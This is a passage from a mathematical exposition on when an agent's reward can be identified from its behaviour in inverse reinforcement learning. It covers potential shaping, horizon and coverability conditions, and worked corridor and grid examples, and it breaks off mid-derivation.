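When the dynamics are uncertain, the average of $v$ over the possible next states replaces $v(s')$.

To prove this, first check that $v$ satisfies the equation for soft values under the reward $f$. The terms in $v(s')$ cancel, and the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{f(s,a)+\gamma v(s')}{\lambda}\Big)=v(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=v(s).$$

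It remains to rule out a second solution $V$. Let $g=(V-v)/\lambda$. Substituting $V$ into the same equation gives

$$\exp(g(s))=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\exp(\gamma g(s')).$$

The right-hand side is an average, so in the state where $g$ is largest it cannot exceed $\exp(\gamma\max g)$, and therefore $\max g\le\gamma\max g$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the maximum cannot be positive. The same argument in the state where $g$ is smallest shows that the minimum cannot be negative. Hence $g=0$ everywhere and $V=v$. Under $f$, $Q-V$ is then $\lambda\log\pi$, which gives back the original policy.

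The family also contains every reward that produces the policy, because any such reward has a soft value function, and choosing that function as $v$ gives the reward back. Any two feasible rewards therefore differ by $v(s)-\gamma v(s')$ for some $v$, which is potential shaping with potential $-v$. Potential shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity when the agent is soft-optimal at a known temperature, but only a small part of it when the agent is optimal.

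Counting gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknowns. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy contains only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $nk-n(k-1)=n$ unknowns free. The corridor has 6 unknowns and 3 independent observed probabilities, which leaves 3 free. The 5 by 5 grid, where the goal's reward is 0 by convention, has 96 unknowns and 72 independent observed probabilities, which leaves 24 free. The optimal agent that mixes evenly over its best actions left 80 free, subject to the inequalities.

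### Another reward for the corridor

Let $v$ be 10 in cell 2 and 0 in cells 1 and 3. Adding $v(s)-0.9\,v(s')$ to the true reward gives another feasible reward, in which every action taken in cell 2 gains 10 and every move into cell 2 loses 9. The table compares this alternative with the true reward. Its last column gives a third feasible reward, the one from Theorem 1 with $v=0$ everywhere.

| Cell | Action | True reward | Alternative reward | $Q$ (true) | $Q$ (alternative) | $\log\pi$ |
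|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0 | 0 | 10.01 | 10.01 | −1.11 |
| 1 | right | 0 | −9 | 10.72 | 10.72 | −0.40 |
| 2 | left | 0 | 10 | 10.01 | 20.01 | −1.90 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 10 | 11.75 | 21.75 | −0.16 |
| 3 | left | 1 | −8 | 11.72 | 11.72 | −1.34 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 1 | 12.75 | 12.75 | −0.31 |

The soft values are 11.12, 21.91 and 13.05 under the alternative reward, compared with 11.12, 11.91 and 13.05 under the true reward. Both $Q$ values in cell 2 rise by 10 and the others stay the same. The difference between the $Q$ values for left and right is therefore unchanged in every cell, and so are all six action probabilities. An optimal agent would also behave the same way, since the change is potential shaping.

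If the alternative reward describes what the agent wants, then the agent likes cell 2 and dislikes travelling there. No recording from this corridor would disprove this, although the two rewards can lead to different behaviour if a wall is moved.

The last column is the logarithm of the observed policy. This reward penalizes each action more the less likely it is, and the entropy bonus exactly cancels the penalty on average. The future is then worth 0 from every cell, so even a far-sighted agent behaves as if it cared only about the present step. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume this by treating action probabilities as proportional to the exponential of the immediate reward. The reward these methods recover fits the data but is little more than a copy of the policy.

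Cao and colleagues also show the problem numerically with a randomly generated decision process that has 10 states, 5 actions, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave an optimiser the exact policy and transition probabilities and used it to search for a reward and values that reproduce the policy. From six random starting points, the fitting error fell almost to zero. The learned policy differed from the true one by on the order of one part in ten thousand, but the learned reward was clearly wrong. More data could not have helped, since the optimiser already had the exact policy and transition probabilities. Under suitable conditions, observing the same agent with a second discount factor could help, and so could a known end to each recording.

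### Boltzmann-rational agents and closed-off cells

Skalse and colleagues prove a matching theorem for soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies. Because their rewards may also depend on the next state, the rewards for an action's possible next states can also change without affecting the policy, as long as their average stays the same. In a deterministic grid, this extra freedom affects only the rewards for moves that cannot happen, and it does not exist for rewards of the form $R(s,a)$. Potential shaping is then the only ambiguity for both kinds of agent.

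The formula for a Boltzmann-rational agent is slightly different, because its values contain no entropy bonus. The best action in each cell falls short of the optimal value by 0, so the observer must compare every action with the most likely one:

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_b\pi(b\mid s)}+v(s)-\gamma v(s').$$

If the corridor agent is soft-optimal and the observer uses this formula by mistake, the inferred rewards are too high by 0.40 in cell 1, 0.16 in cell 2 and 0.31 in cell 3. No choice of $v$ removes these errors, because they differ between cells but not between the actions in a cell. The errors are moderate compared with a true reward of 1.

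An observer who sees only trajectories learns almost as much about the reward as one who sees the policy, because both kinds of agent eventually reveal their policy in every state they can reach from the start. Skalse and colleagues show that the only extra ambiguity is in the rewards for transitions the agent can never reach, which can take any value. For instance, if walls enclose the middle cell of the 5 by 5 grid, an observer who knows the policy in that cell is left with 24 free numbers for the whole grid, while one who has only trajectories is left with 27, because all four rewards in the enclosed cell are free instead of one number.

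### How many recordings are enough

An agent may be able to reach a cell but go there very rarely. At a temperature of 0.1, the corridor agent in cell 2 goes left about once in 27 million visits. In principle this agent reveals as much as the one at $\lambda=1$, but collecting the evidence would take too many visits to be practical. At a very high temperature, all actions become almost equally likely, so small errors in the estimated probabilities hide the differences between actions.

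At $\lambda=1$, the estimated gap between the two $Q$ values should have a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N\times0.85\times0.15}$ after $N$ visits to cell 2, so the squared error is proportional to $1/N$. The true gap is 1.74, and the standard error is 0.28 after 100 visits and 0.028 after 10,000.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a rate of this kind for a whole reward function. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and a soft-optimal model of the agent, and their states and actions can be continuous. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as "this move reaches the goal", and the observer wants the weights $\theta$. The method chooses the weights that minimise

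$$J^*(\theta)-\theta\cdot\hat\phi,$$

where $J^*(\theta)$ is the best achievable return including entropy bonuses, and $\hat\phi$ is the average feature total in the recordings. Apart from the agent's own entropy, which does not depend on $\theta$, this difference is how far the recorded behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour under the weights $\theta$. In a deterministic environment, the same weights also make the recorded actions as likely as possible.

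After $n$ recordings, the squared error in the weights is of order $1/n$. Earlier guarantees for imitation quality had the slower rate $1/\sqrt n$, and earlier guarantees for the weights required the recordings to cover all states. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent is soft-optimal for some weights, the leading term is $\lambda d/n$. With $d = 3$ features, a temperature of $\lambda = 1$ and $n = 500$ recordings, it is 0.006. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on this order. They show that, for any method, some weights near any given choice lead to an error of at least a constant times $\lambda d/n$ with probability at least one half.

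The error measure, however, weights each direction of error by the curvature of $J^*$, so errors that hardly affect behaviour hardly count. If the curvature in some direction is 0.0001, the ordinary squared error in that direction can be 10,000 times the figure from the theorem. If the curvature is zero, changing the weights in that direction has no effect on behaviour, so no number of recordings will determine their values in that direction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these flat directions are the same for every choice of weights, which makes them a property of the features and the environment. Their result extends the identifiability results of Cao and colleagues beyond finite grids, but they report no experiments.

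### Three weights on an 8 by 8 grid

econirl's *Gridworld navigation* (2026), a page of software documentation generated in June 2026, reports a simulation that tests such methods on a deterministic grid. The econirl package estimates rewards from behaviour. Its simulated agent starts in the top left corner of an 8 by 8 grid, can move in four directions or stay put, and heads for an absorbing goal in the bottom right corner. The temperature is 1 and the discount factor 0.95. Each of three replications has 500 recordings of 20 steps.

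The reward has three features with unknown weights:

- a step feature, equal to 1 in every cell except the goal, with a true weight of −0.1
- a goal feature, equal to 1 when the chosen move reaches the goal, with a true weight of 10
- a distance feature, equal to minus the number of moves to the goal divided by 16, with a true weight of 0.1

The documentation gives two ranks for the step, distance and goal features. The design rank is the number of linearly independent columns in a table with one column for each feature and one row for each state and action. This rank is 3, so different weights always give different rewards. The action-contrast rank is the rank after subtracting one action's row from the rows for the other actions in the same cell. The step and distance features have the same value for every action in a cell, so their columns become zero. Only the goal column is left, so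 the rank is 1.

The documentation's conclusion that the step and distance features "cancel out of every choice probability" is true only of an agent that ignores the future. The corridor is a counterexample. Its reward depends only on the cell, so its action-contrast rank is 0, but the agent still goes right from cell 2 with probability 0.85 because cell 3 has a higher value than cell 1. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the cell can use the three probabilities to calculate all differences between the corridor's values, and hence the reward up to a constant.

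In the 8 by 8 grid, Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues implies that the agent's choices determine two of the three directions. Suppose the step weight rises by 1 and the goal weight by 19, and the agent collects the goal bonus once, on arrival. It then gains 1 on every step before the last and 20 on the last. At a discount factor of 0.95, a gain of 20 is worth exactly as much as 1 per step forever, so every trajectory from outside the goal gains the same total of 20 and the behaviour stays the same. (The printed formula pays the bonus again in each later period at the goal. This changes the 19 to 0.95 but still leaves one free combination.)

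No such trick works for the distance weight, because moving closer to the goal changes the distance penalty in later cells but staying put does not. Unlimited data would therefore determine this weight, but 500 recordings may constrain it only weakly, because with a weight of 0.1, one cell of distance changes the reward by only 0.00625 per step. A rank test that accounted for later steps would compare the long-run feature totals that follow each action. The curvature matrix of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour is built from such comparisons.

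The simulation compared twelve methods by the distance between their estimated action probabilities and the true ones. A distance of 0 means the two agree exactly. These are the results for eight of them:

| Method | Approach | Policy error |
|---|---|---|
| NFXP | solves the agent's problem again for each trial set of weights | 0.0004 |
| MPEC | searches for weights and values at the same time | 0.0004 |
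| CCP | works backwards from estimated action probabilities | 0.0081 |
| f-IRL | fits a separate reward to each state and action | 0.0509 |
| Behavioural cloning | copies the recorded choices without a reward | 0.1298 |
| MCE-IRL | matches feature totals under a soft-optimal model | 0.3632 |
| AIRL | trains a reward to tell recorded from generated behaviour | 0.6152 |
| IQ-Learn | learns soft $Q$ values directly | 0.6165 |

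The errors of the other four methods lie between 0.04 and 0.40. NFXP, MPEC and CCP, which come from econometrics, are given the form of the reward and have to estimate only three numbers, so recordings from one part of the grid help them predict choices elsewhere. Behavioural cloning has to learn about rarely visited cells separately. Another version of econirl's *Gridworld navigation* adds grids with 36 and 100 cells, where the econometric methods again follow the behaviour closely. The documentation does not report the weights these methods estimate, on the grounds that the data cannot separate them.

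The paper attributes MCE-IRL's poor score to drift along the unidentified directions, and notes that the policy collapsed in one of the three replications. But drift along directions that don't affect choices would not make the policy worse. Unfinished optimisation is a more likely cause, since the method failed its convergence check in all three. With so few replications and only one setup for each method, the table is weak evidence about which method is best in general. It does show that a method can match behaviour almost perfectly even when the reward behind it is not unique.

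### When the observer has the wrong model of the agent

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. A wrong temperature does the least harm. Rewards of 0, 0 and 2 at $\lambda=2$ produce the same corridor behaviour as rewards of 0, 0 and 1 at $\lambda=1$, so the observer can recover the scale of the reward only if it knows the temperature. The ranking of policies by return does not depend on that scale, and Skalse and Abate (2024) confirm in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a wrong temperature alone leaves the ranking intact.

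They find that a wrong discount factor can do far more damage. Their measure of the distance between two rewards runs from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards. This is because potential shaping cancels only with the right discount factor.

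Suppose the corridor agent discounts by 0.9 and the observer believes the factor is 0.89. The observer's feasible set includes a reward that adds 1,000 to the value of cell 2. This addition doesn't change the optimal policy at 0.89, but at 0.9 it acts as a bonus of 10 for every move into cell 2. An optimal planner with the true discount factor would move back and forth between cells 2 and 3 and earn a true return of about 4.3 from cell 1 instead of 8.1. If the reward added only 10 to the value of cell 2, the bonus would be 0.1 and the planner would still stay in cell 3.

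The theorem therefore describes the worst reward the observer might pick, and large potentials make that reward so bad. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these failures, provided the true reward is still allowed. They prove a similar result for any error in the assumed dynamics, however small, using rewards that depend on the next state. Changing such rewards can leave their average under the assumed dynamics the same while greatly changing their average under the true dynamics.

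A small error in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preferences. State-only rewards of 0, 0 and 0.001 give the corridor agent almost even odds in every cell, and so do rewards of 0, 0 and −0.001. The two policies differ by less than 0.001 in each probability, but the preferences behind them are exact opposites. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this weakness, including the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models. The $1/n$ rate of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour is consistent with this result because they measure the error in the weights themselves, and a small error there is enough to reverse the preferences of a nearly indifferent agent.

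An observer who knows nothing about how an agent plans can learn nothing about its reward from its behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, for example one that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. An agent that always goes right in the corridor could want to reach cell 3 and plan optimally, or it could hate cell 3 and always choose the worst action by its own standards.

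A preference for simple explanations does not remove the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A few extra instructions turn any pair of planner and reward into the pair with both reversed, so the agent that hates cell 3 is about as simple as the one that likes it. The simplest pairs include an agent with no preferences that follows a fixed script, and a short-sighted agent that receives a reward of 1 for whatever it was going to do anyway. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Nobody knows how to define "reasonable" exactly, but the argument only needs a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

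Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, because the reversed pair can make the same predictions there too. The observer needs an assumption about the agent's rationality or goals that does not come from the behaviour. The soft-optimal model is one such assumption. It rules out the agent that hates cell 3, because a soft-optimal agent with that preference would go left more often than right.

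## A grid in which the agent cannot stand still

If a soft-optimal agent acts forever, its policy leaves one free number per cell in the reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) find in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the agent must instead stop after a known number of decisions, its behaviour in a deterministic environment often determines the reward up to a single added constant. The exceptions include periodic environments, such as a chessboard on which the agent must step to a cell of the other colour every time.

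### Learning the return of every route

Kim and colleagues number the agent's decisions from 0 to $T$. They set the temperature to 1 and assign zero value to anything that happens after the last decision.

In a deterministic environment with one starting cell, choosing actions amounts to choosing a route. If the entropy bonus is not discounted, the bonuses along the way add up to the entropy of the choice among whole routes. The agent's problem then has the same form as the single-state maximisation behind the soft-optimal formula, with routes in place of actions. The solution is again exponential:

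$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{G(\tau)}}{Z},$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the return of route $\tau$ and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{G}$ over all possible routes. If one route is 2.72 times as likely as another, its return is 1 higher. An observer with unlimited recordings therefore knows every route's return up to one common constant.

A discounted bonus changes the route probabilities but not this conclusion. Multiplying the soft-optimal formula for each decision by $\gamma^t$ and adding up gives

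$$G(\tau)=V_0(s_0)+\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The observer knows everything on the right except $V_0(s_0)$, the value of the start, which is the same for every route.

Kim and colleagues call two rewards trajectory equivalent if, for any given start, their returns differ by the same constant on every route. An environment is weakly identifiable if two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they are trajectory equivalent. They prove in Theorem 1 that every deterministic environment with a single starting state is weakly identifiable for a soft-optimal agent, whatever the horizon.

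This can fail when the dynamics are random. In their counterexample, every action sends the agent to a random state, with all states equally likely. The reward is the same everywhere except in one state, where it is 10 higher. Since no action affects where the agent goes, it maximizes its entropy bonus by choosing evenly among its actions. It would do the same if the reward were constant. But the two rewards are not trajectory equivalent, because under the first, routes through the higher-reward state have higher returns.

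The same example shows the error in a formula that Kim and colleagues describe as a common misconception. The formula gives the agent's route distribution as $e^{G(\tau)}$ multiplied by the transition probabilities along the route, even when the dynamics are random. Here it predicts that the agent visits the favoured state far more often than the dynamics allow.

### From returns to individual rewards

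The returns alone are usually not enough to predict behaviour in a changed grid. Kim and colleagues call an environment strongly identifiable if behaviour determines the reward of every action in every state up to one added constant.

Recovering rewards from returns is a problem in linear algebra. The visit-count matrix now has one row for every possible route and one column for every state-action pair. For a weakly identifiable environment with one start and no discounting, Kim and colleagues show that the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the columns of this matrix are linearly independent. This means the routes must vary enough for their returns to distinguish the rewards of different state-action pairs.

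The smallest chessboard grid is a two-by-two square, with $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ white and $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ black. In each cell the agent has two actions, one that moves it to the other column and one that moves it to the other row. Both take it to a cell of the other colour. If the agent starts on white and makes five decisions, it makes three of them on white cells and two on black cells, whatever route it takes. Adding 2 to the reward of each white cell and subtracting 3 from the reward of each black cell therefore leaves every undiscounted return unchanged.

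With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to white cells and −10 to black cells has the same effect. From a white start, the additions are

$$9-0.9\times10+0.81\times9-0.729\times10+\dots=(9-9)+(7.29-7.29)+\dots=0.$$

From a black start they add up to −10 in the long run. If the episode ends after an odd number of decisions from white, or an even number from black, one term is left over, but it is the same for every route from that start. The agent's preferences among routes therefore don't change, and an observer can't detect the addition from its behaviour.

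This pair of numbers is convenient because the additions cancel, but any other pair would be equally undetectable. The starting cell determines the colour of the agent's cell at each step, so adding 9 to the white cells alone adds the same total to every route from that start. Changing the discount factor would not reveal the change, for the same reason. Cao and colleagues use the general form of the cancelling pair in a proof, adding $c$ to one group of states and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from the group that always comes next.

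For rewards that depend on the action, a single start can leave even more freedom. Suppose every recording starts on white and ends with a decision on white. Add 1 to both actions in the white cell $(2,2)$, and subtract 0.9 from every move into it. The gain at each visit to $(2,2)$ then cancels the loss from the previous move, so no return changes. Recordings that end with a decision on black would reveal this change, because the last move might incur the loss without the later gain, but they would not reveal the difference between the colours.

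A waiting action exposes the altered reward. An agent on white that waits once and then acts again receives additions of $9+0.9\times9=17.1$ over the two decisions, while one that steps to black and then acts receives $9-9=0$. Unless the true reward offset this difference, an agent with the altered reward would wait much more often, and the observer would notice. A wall has the same effect, since an agent that pushes against it stays in its cell. The corridor and the 5 by 5 grid don't have this problem because both have such walls.

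### What happens when the agent may wait

The undetected addition is harmless as long as the board stays the same. The following example is a calculation from the theorems, not an experiment that Kim and colleagues ran. Suppose the black cell $(2,1)$ has a goal worth 1 for each visit, and the observer ends up with the altered reward.

| Cell | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| White cells | 0 | 9 |
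| Black cell without the goal | 0 | −10 |
| Black cell with the goal | 1 | −9 |

At a temperature of 1, both rewards give the same soft-optimal policy. From a white cell, the agent steps to the goal with probability 0.71, except at its last decision, when the probability is 0.5 because no later reward depends on the move. From a black cell, it always chooses evenly between the two white cells because they are equally good. An optimal agent would also behave the same under both rewards, alternating between the goal and a white cell.

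If the agent also has a waiting action in every cell, with the same reward as the other actions there, and can act indefinitely, the best plan under the true reward is to go to the goal and stay. From a white cell, this returns $0.9\times10=9$. Under the learned reward, staying on white earns 9 per step and returns 90 in total, while alternating between white and the goal returns only about 4.7. An optimal planner with the learned reward therefore waits on its white cell forever and gets a true return of 0. If it starts at the goal, it leaves immediately and never comes back.

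Noise would barely help. A soft-optimal planner at temperature 1 would leave its white cell about once in four million steps.

An addition smaller than 9 can also make the planner choose wrongly. If the learned reward adds $c$ to white cells and subtracts $c/0.9$ from black ones, waiting on white is worth $10c$ and going to the goal to stay is worth $9-9c$. The planner therefore waits on white whenever $c$ exceeds about 0.47, less than half the value of the goal. An observer might avoid this mistake by preferring a reward with a small $c$, but nothing in the recordings supports that preference.

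### Coverability and cycle lengths

Kim and colleagues draw a domain graph to find out which environments have this defect. The graph has a vertex for each state-action pair $(s,a)$ and an arrow from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$ whenever action $a$ in state $s$ can lead to $s'$. For the four-cell board, it has 8 vertices, each with two outgoing arrows.

The graph is coverable if, from some initial vertex, there is a number of steps $t$ after which the agent could be at any vertex. The same $t$ must work for every vertex. On the chessboard, the agent can eventually reach every cell, but after any given number of steps it can only be on cells of one colour, so the graph is not coverable.

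A graph is strongly connected if the agent can get from any vertex to any other. Kim and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that a weakly identifiable environment on such a graph is strongly identifiable only if the graph is coverable, however long the horizon. Conversely, if the graph can be covered in $T_0$ steps, any horizon $T\ge2T_0$ is enough to identify the reward.

The factor of 2 arises because after $T_0$ steps the agent could be in any cell, and the remaining steps allow the cells to be compared. Let $d(s,a)$ be a change to the reward that adds the same total to every route, and work backwards from the end. With one decision left, $d$ cannot depend on the action, since otherwise two routes that differ only in their last action would have different totals. With two decisions left, $d$ must be equal in all the cells the agent could step to next. With three left, it must also be equal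 in all the cells exactly two steps away. With $T_0+1$ left, $d$ must be equal in all the cells the agent could reach in exactly $T_0$ steps. From the starting cell, the agent could reach every cell in that many steps, so $d$ is constant.

If the four-cell board has a waiting action in every cell, $T_0$ is 3. The theorem then requires $T\ge6$, which means at least seven decisions because the numbering starts at 0.

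Searching for $T_0$ directly can be tedious, but strongly connected graphs have an equivalent condition on cycles. A cycle is a path that returns to where it began, and a graph is aperiodic if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. Kim and colleagues prove that a strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic. For instance, if an environment has cycles of lengths 2 and 3, the agent can combine them to take any number of steps from 2 upwards. By adding cycles, it can make a short route to one cell and a long route to another take the same number of steps.

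On the chessboard every cycle has even length. Allowing the agent to wait in just one cell adds a cycle of length 1, which makes the graph aperiodic. A diagonal move would also make it aperiodic, without letting the agent stand still, because going right, up and then diagonally back takes three steps.

An observer can test for this without listing the cycles. The observer labels each vertex with the length of a shortest path from the start, then calculates $i+1-j$ for each arrow from a vertex with label $i$ to one with label $j$. The greatest common divisor of these numbers is also the greatest common divisor of the cycle lengths. On the chessboard, a move away from the start gives 0 and a move back gives 2, so the divisor is 2 and the grid fails the test. A waiting action gives 1, which makes the divisor 1, so a grid with waiting passes. The test takes time proportional to the number of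 arrows. Passing means that some horizon is long enough, but the horizon of the available recordings may still be too short.

If the graph is not strongly connected, coverability is still sufficient but no longer necessary. Kim and colleagues test for coverability by raising the matrix of transition probabilities to the power of the number of vertices squared and checking that the rows for the initial vertices contain no zeros. The 5 by 5 grid with its absorbing goal is one such graph, provided that we treat the goal as an ordinary cell that the agent cannot leave. The agent can use up spare steps by pushing against the outer walls, so after 8 steps it could be in any of the 25 cells. Seventeen decisions are then enough to determine all 100 rewards up to a constant.

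### Why a deadline removes the free numbers

This is compatible with Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, which applies to an agent with an infinite future and a policy that is the same at every time. For such an agent, any choice of one number per cell gives a reward that fits the policy. An agent with a deadline changes its policy as the deadline approaches, and the observer can compare its choices at different times.

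The table gives the probability of going right in the original corridor, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Decisions left | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| no limit | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

At the last decision only the immediate reward counts, so even odds in every cell mean that the reward does not depend on the action. At the decision before that, the agent in cell 2 chooses between moving to cell 1 and moving to cell 3. The log odds divided by the discount factor, $\log(0.711/0.289)/0.9=1$, give the difference between the rewards of those two cells. The even odds in cell 1 mean that cells 1 and 2 have the same reward. If the observer has seen the agent in every cell at both of these times, two rows of the table identify the reward up to a constant.

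An earlier example added 10 to the reward for every action in cell 2 and subtracted 9 from the reward for every move into it, which did not change the policy when there was no time limit. With one decision left, an agent with that reward would go right from cell 1 with a probability of only about 0.0001, because it would lose 9 on the move and have no time to collect the 10. With 50 decisions left, the added and subtracted rewards change the differences between returns by only about 0.05. Most of the evidence against such a reward comes from the end of the episode, so recordings that leave out the final decisions can be nearly as ambiguous as those of an agent that acts forever.

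The result assumes that the observer knows when the episode ends, what the final state is worth, and that the reward does not change over time. The free numbers return if the agent's deadline is infinitely far away. They also return if the final state's reward is unknown, because a change in that reward can cancel the term that potential shaping leaves at the end of the episode.

If the reward can change over time, the ambiguity is larger. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, restate a result of Cao and colleagues that allows a separate free number for each state at each decision. In the corridor with three decisions, 9 of the 18 numbers are free. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that time-varying potential shaping and reward changes at state-action pairs the agent never visits together account for all the ambiguity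 in continuous environments too.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay replace the assumption that the reward is constant with the weaker assumption that it rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, extending each stretch for as long as a single reward can explain it and then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible reward changes and takes polynomial time. The method gives the observer a principled way to choose among the feasible rewards, but its assumption would not fit an agent whose preferences change often.

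Kim and colleagues apply their result to the example of a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value from how they behave in a maze with cheese, scents and traps. They recommend designing the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is. This is easy to arrange, but the other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The mouse would have to know how many decisions it has left, and its preferences would have to stay the same throughout the trial, but a mouse that has just eaten may care less about cheese.

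### Random dynamics

Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics and to any known reward $g$ for the final state. They number the $T$ decisions from 0 to $T-1$. Their first condition is full access: the agent has a positive probability of being in any given state at the last decision. By Theorem 3, a reward that does not change over time is identifiable up to a constant only if the environment has full access at some sufficiently late time. The chessboard fails this condition, as does an environment in which the agent leaves its starting state and can never return. In the second case, the reward is not identifiable because adding a constant to the starting state's reward affects no choice.

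The second condition is full action rank. For each sequence of actions, calculate the expected discounted number of visits to each state, and write these numbers as a row. An environment with $n$ states has full action rank if $n$ of the rows are linearly independent. Unlike the matrix of Kim and colleagues, this one needs a column only for each state, because the last decision takes care of the actions. There,

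$$R(s,a)=v(s)+\lambda\log\pi_{T-1}(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[g(s')],$$

where $v(s)$ is the value of state $s$ with one decision left. The observer knows everything except these $n$ values. Each sequence of actions then gives an equation for the value of the start, consisting of a known number plus the visits in its row multiplied by the unknown $v(s)$. With $n$ independent rows, the equations determine $v$ up to a constant, and therefore the reward too. Theorem 4 says that full access and full action rank together are sufficient, and that full access without full action rank is not.

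Their example has three states and no way to stand still. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The cycles have lengths 2 and 3, so the graph is aperiodic. Without discounting, four decisions starting in A are not enough. The possible routes are ABAB, ABAC and ACBA, which together can end in any state, but every one of them visits A exactly twice, so adding any amount to A's reward doesn't change the policy. A fifth decision solves the problem, since ABABA visits A three times and ACBAC only twice.

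Corollary 1 of Cao and colleagues bounds the horizon needed in deterministic environments. If the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every state in at most $d$ steps, $d+1$ decisions are enough. This bound is much smaller than $2T_0$ in both of the grids above, falling from seven decisions to three on the four-cell board with waiting and from seventeen to nine on the 5 by 5 grid. If the agent cannot wait at the start but can return there by cycles of lengths $a$ and $b$ with no common factor, $d+ab$ decisions are enough. For the three-state example that comes to seven, two more than necessary. These bounds describe what can be recovered once the policy is known, and Cao and colleagues note that estimating a policy that changes over time takes many separate episodes.

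The same bounds hold for random dynamics if, in every state, the agent has at least as many actions with linearly independent effects as there are possible next states. It can then distinguish the next states as well as if it could choose them directly. In the counterexample of Kim and colleagues, this condition fails completely because all actions have the same effect.

Checking full action rank by listing action sequences quickly becomes impractical. With four actions and 15 decisions, about 268 million sequences of 14 moves can affect which cells the agent visits. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) avoids the list by treating the rewards and the values at each time as unknowns in one system of linear equations. It then counts the independent changes to the reward that leave the policy the same. If adding a constant is the only such change, the reward is strongly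 identifiable. This test takes polynomial time. A related test checks weak identifiability under random dynamics, for which Kim and colleagues had no method.

They tried the test on a 5 by 5 grid with 15 decisions and one starting cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent goes to a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The reward was strongly identifiable whichever starting cell they used. When they removed the chance of staying in place, the reward was no longer strongly identifiable, as the chessboard argument predicts. The sufficient condition of Cao and colleagues does not cover the original grid, because an interior cell has five possible next cells and only four actions. The reward can therefore be identified even when the agent has less control over its next cell than their condition requires.

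Two other versions of the grid were not strongly identifiable, even though the agent could stay still. In one, the agent started inside a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter. In the other, a wall forced an agent starting in the bottom left corner to travel up the left-hand column before it could reach the rest of the grid. In both cases, the ambiguity was in the rewards of the cells in the strip or column.

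Knowing the form of the reward can make up for such a layout. Shehab and colleagues placed two landmarks, a burger restaurant and a charging station, in the grid with the walled-off column. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the agent's distances from the two, so the observer only had to find two weights. The reward was strongly identifiable in all four placements they show. In three of them, the behaviour determined the reward exactly, with no unknown constant, because no combination of the two distances is the same in every cell. Landmarks in opposite corners would leave the constant unknown, because the two distances add up to 8 in every cell.

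## Using the learned reward after a wall is moved

In the corridor, the alternative reward from the earlier table adds 10 to every action in cell 2 and subtracts 9 from every move into that cell. An observer can plan as well with it as with the true reward, as long as the corridor stays the same. Suppose someone closes the passage between cells 1 and 2. Pushing left in cell 2 now leaves the agent where it is instead of taking it to cell 1.

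An agent that starts in cell 2 can push left forever and collect a learned reward of 10 at every step, for a return of 100. If it goes right and stays in cell 3, it gets 10 for the first step and 1 for each later step, for a return of $10+0.9\times10=19$. An optimal planner with the learned reward therefore keeps pushing against the wall. Its true return is 0, whereas going right would have earned 9.

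Starting in cell 3 is hardly better. Under the learned reward, stepping left and then pushing against the wall is worth $-8+0.9\times100=82$, compared with 10 for staying. So the planner leaves the only cell with a true reward and gets a true return of 1 instead of 10. In the open corridor, an agent lost 9 by re-entering cell 2 before it could collect another 10. With the wall in place, it can collect the 10 repeatedly without that loss.

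### The rule for changed transitions

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shaped reward can stop being equivalent to the true one as soon as an action leads to a different state. In a deterministic grid, it is easy to calculate the size of the error. Let $s_{\text{old}}$ be the cell to which action $a$ led when the observer learned the reward, and $s_{\text{new}}$ the cell to which it leads now. The learned reward is

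$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+v(s)-\gamma v(s_{\text{old}})$$

for some unknown numbers $v$. Adding and subtracting $\gamma v(s_{\text{new}})$ gives

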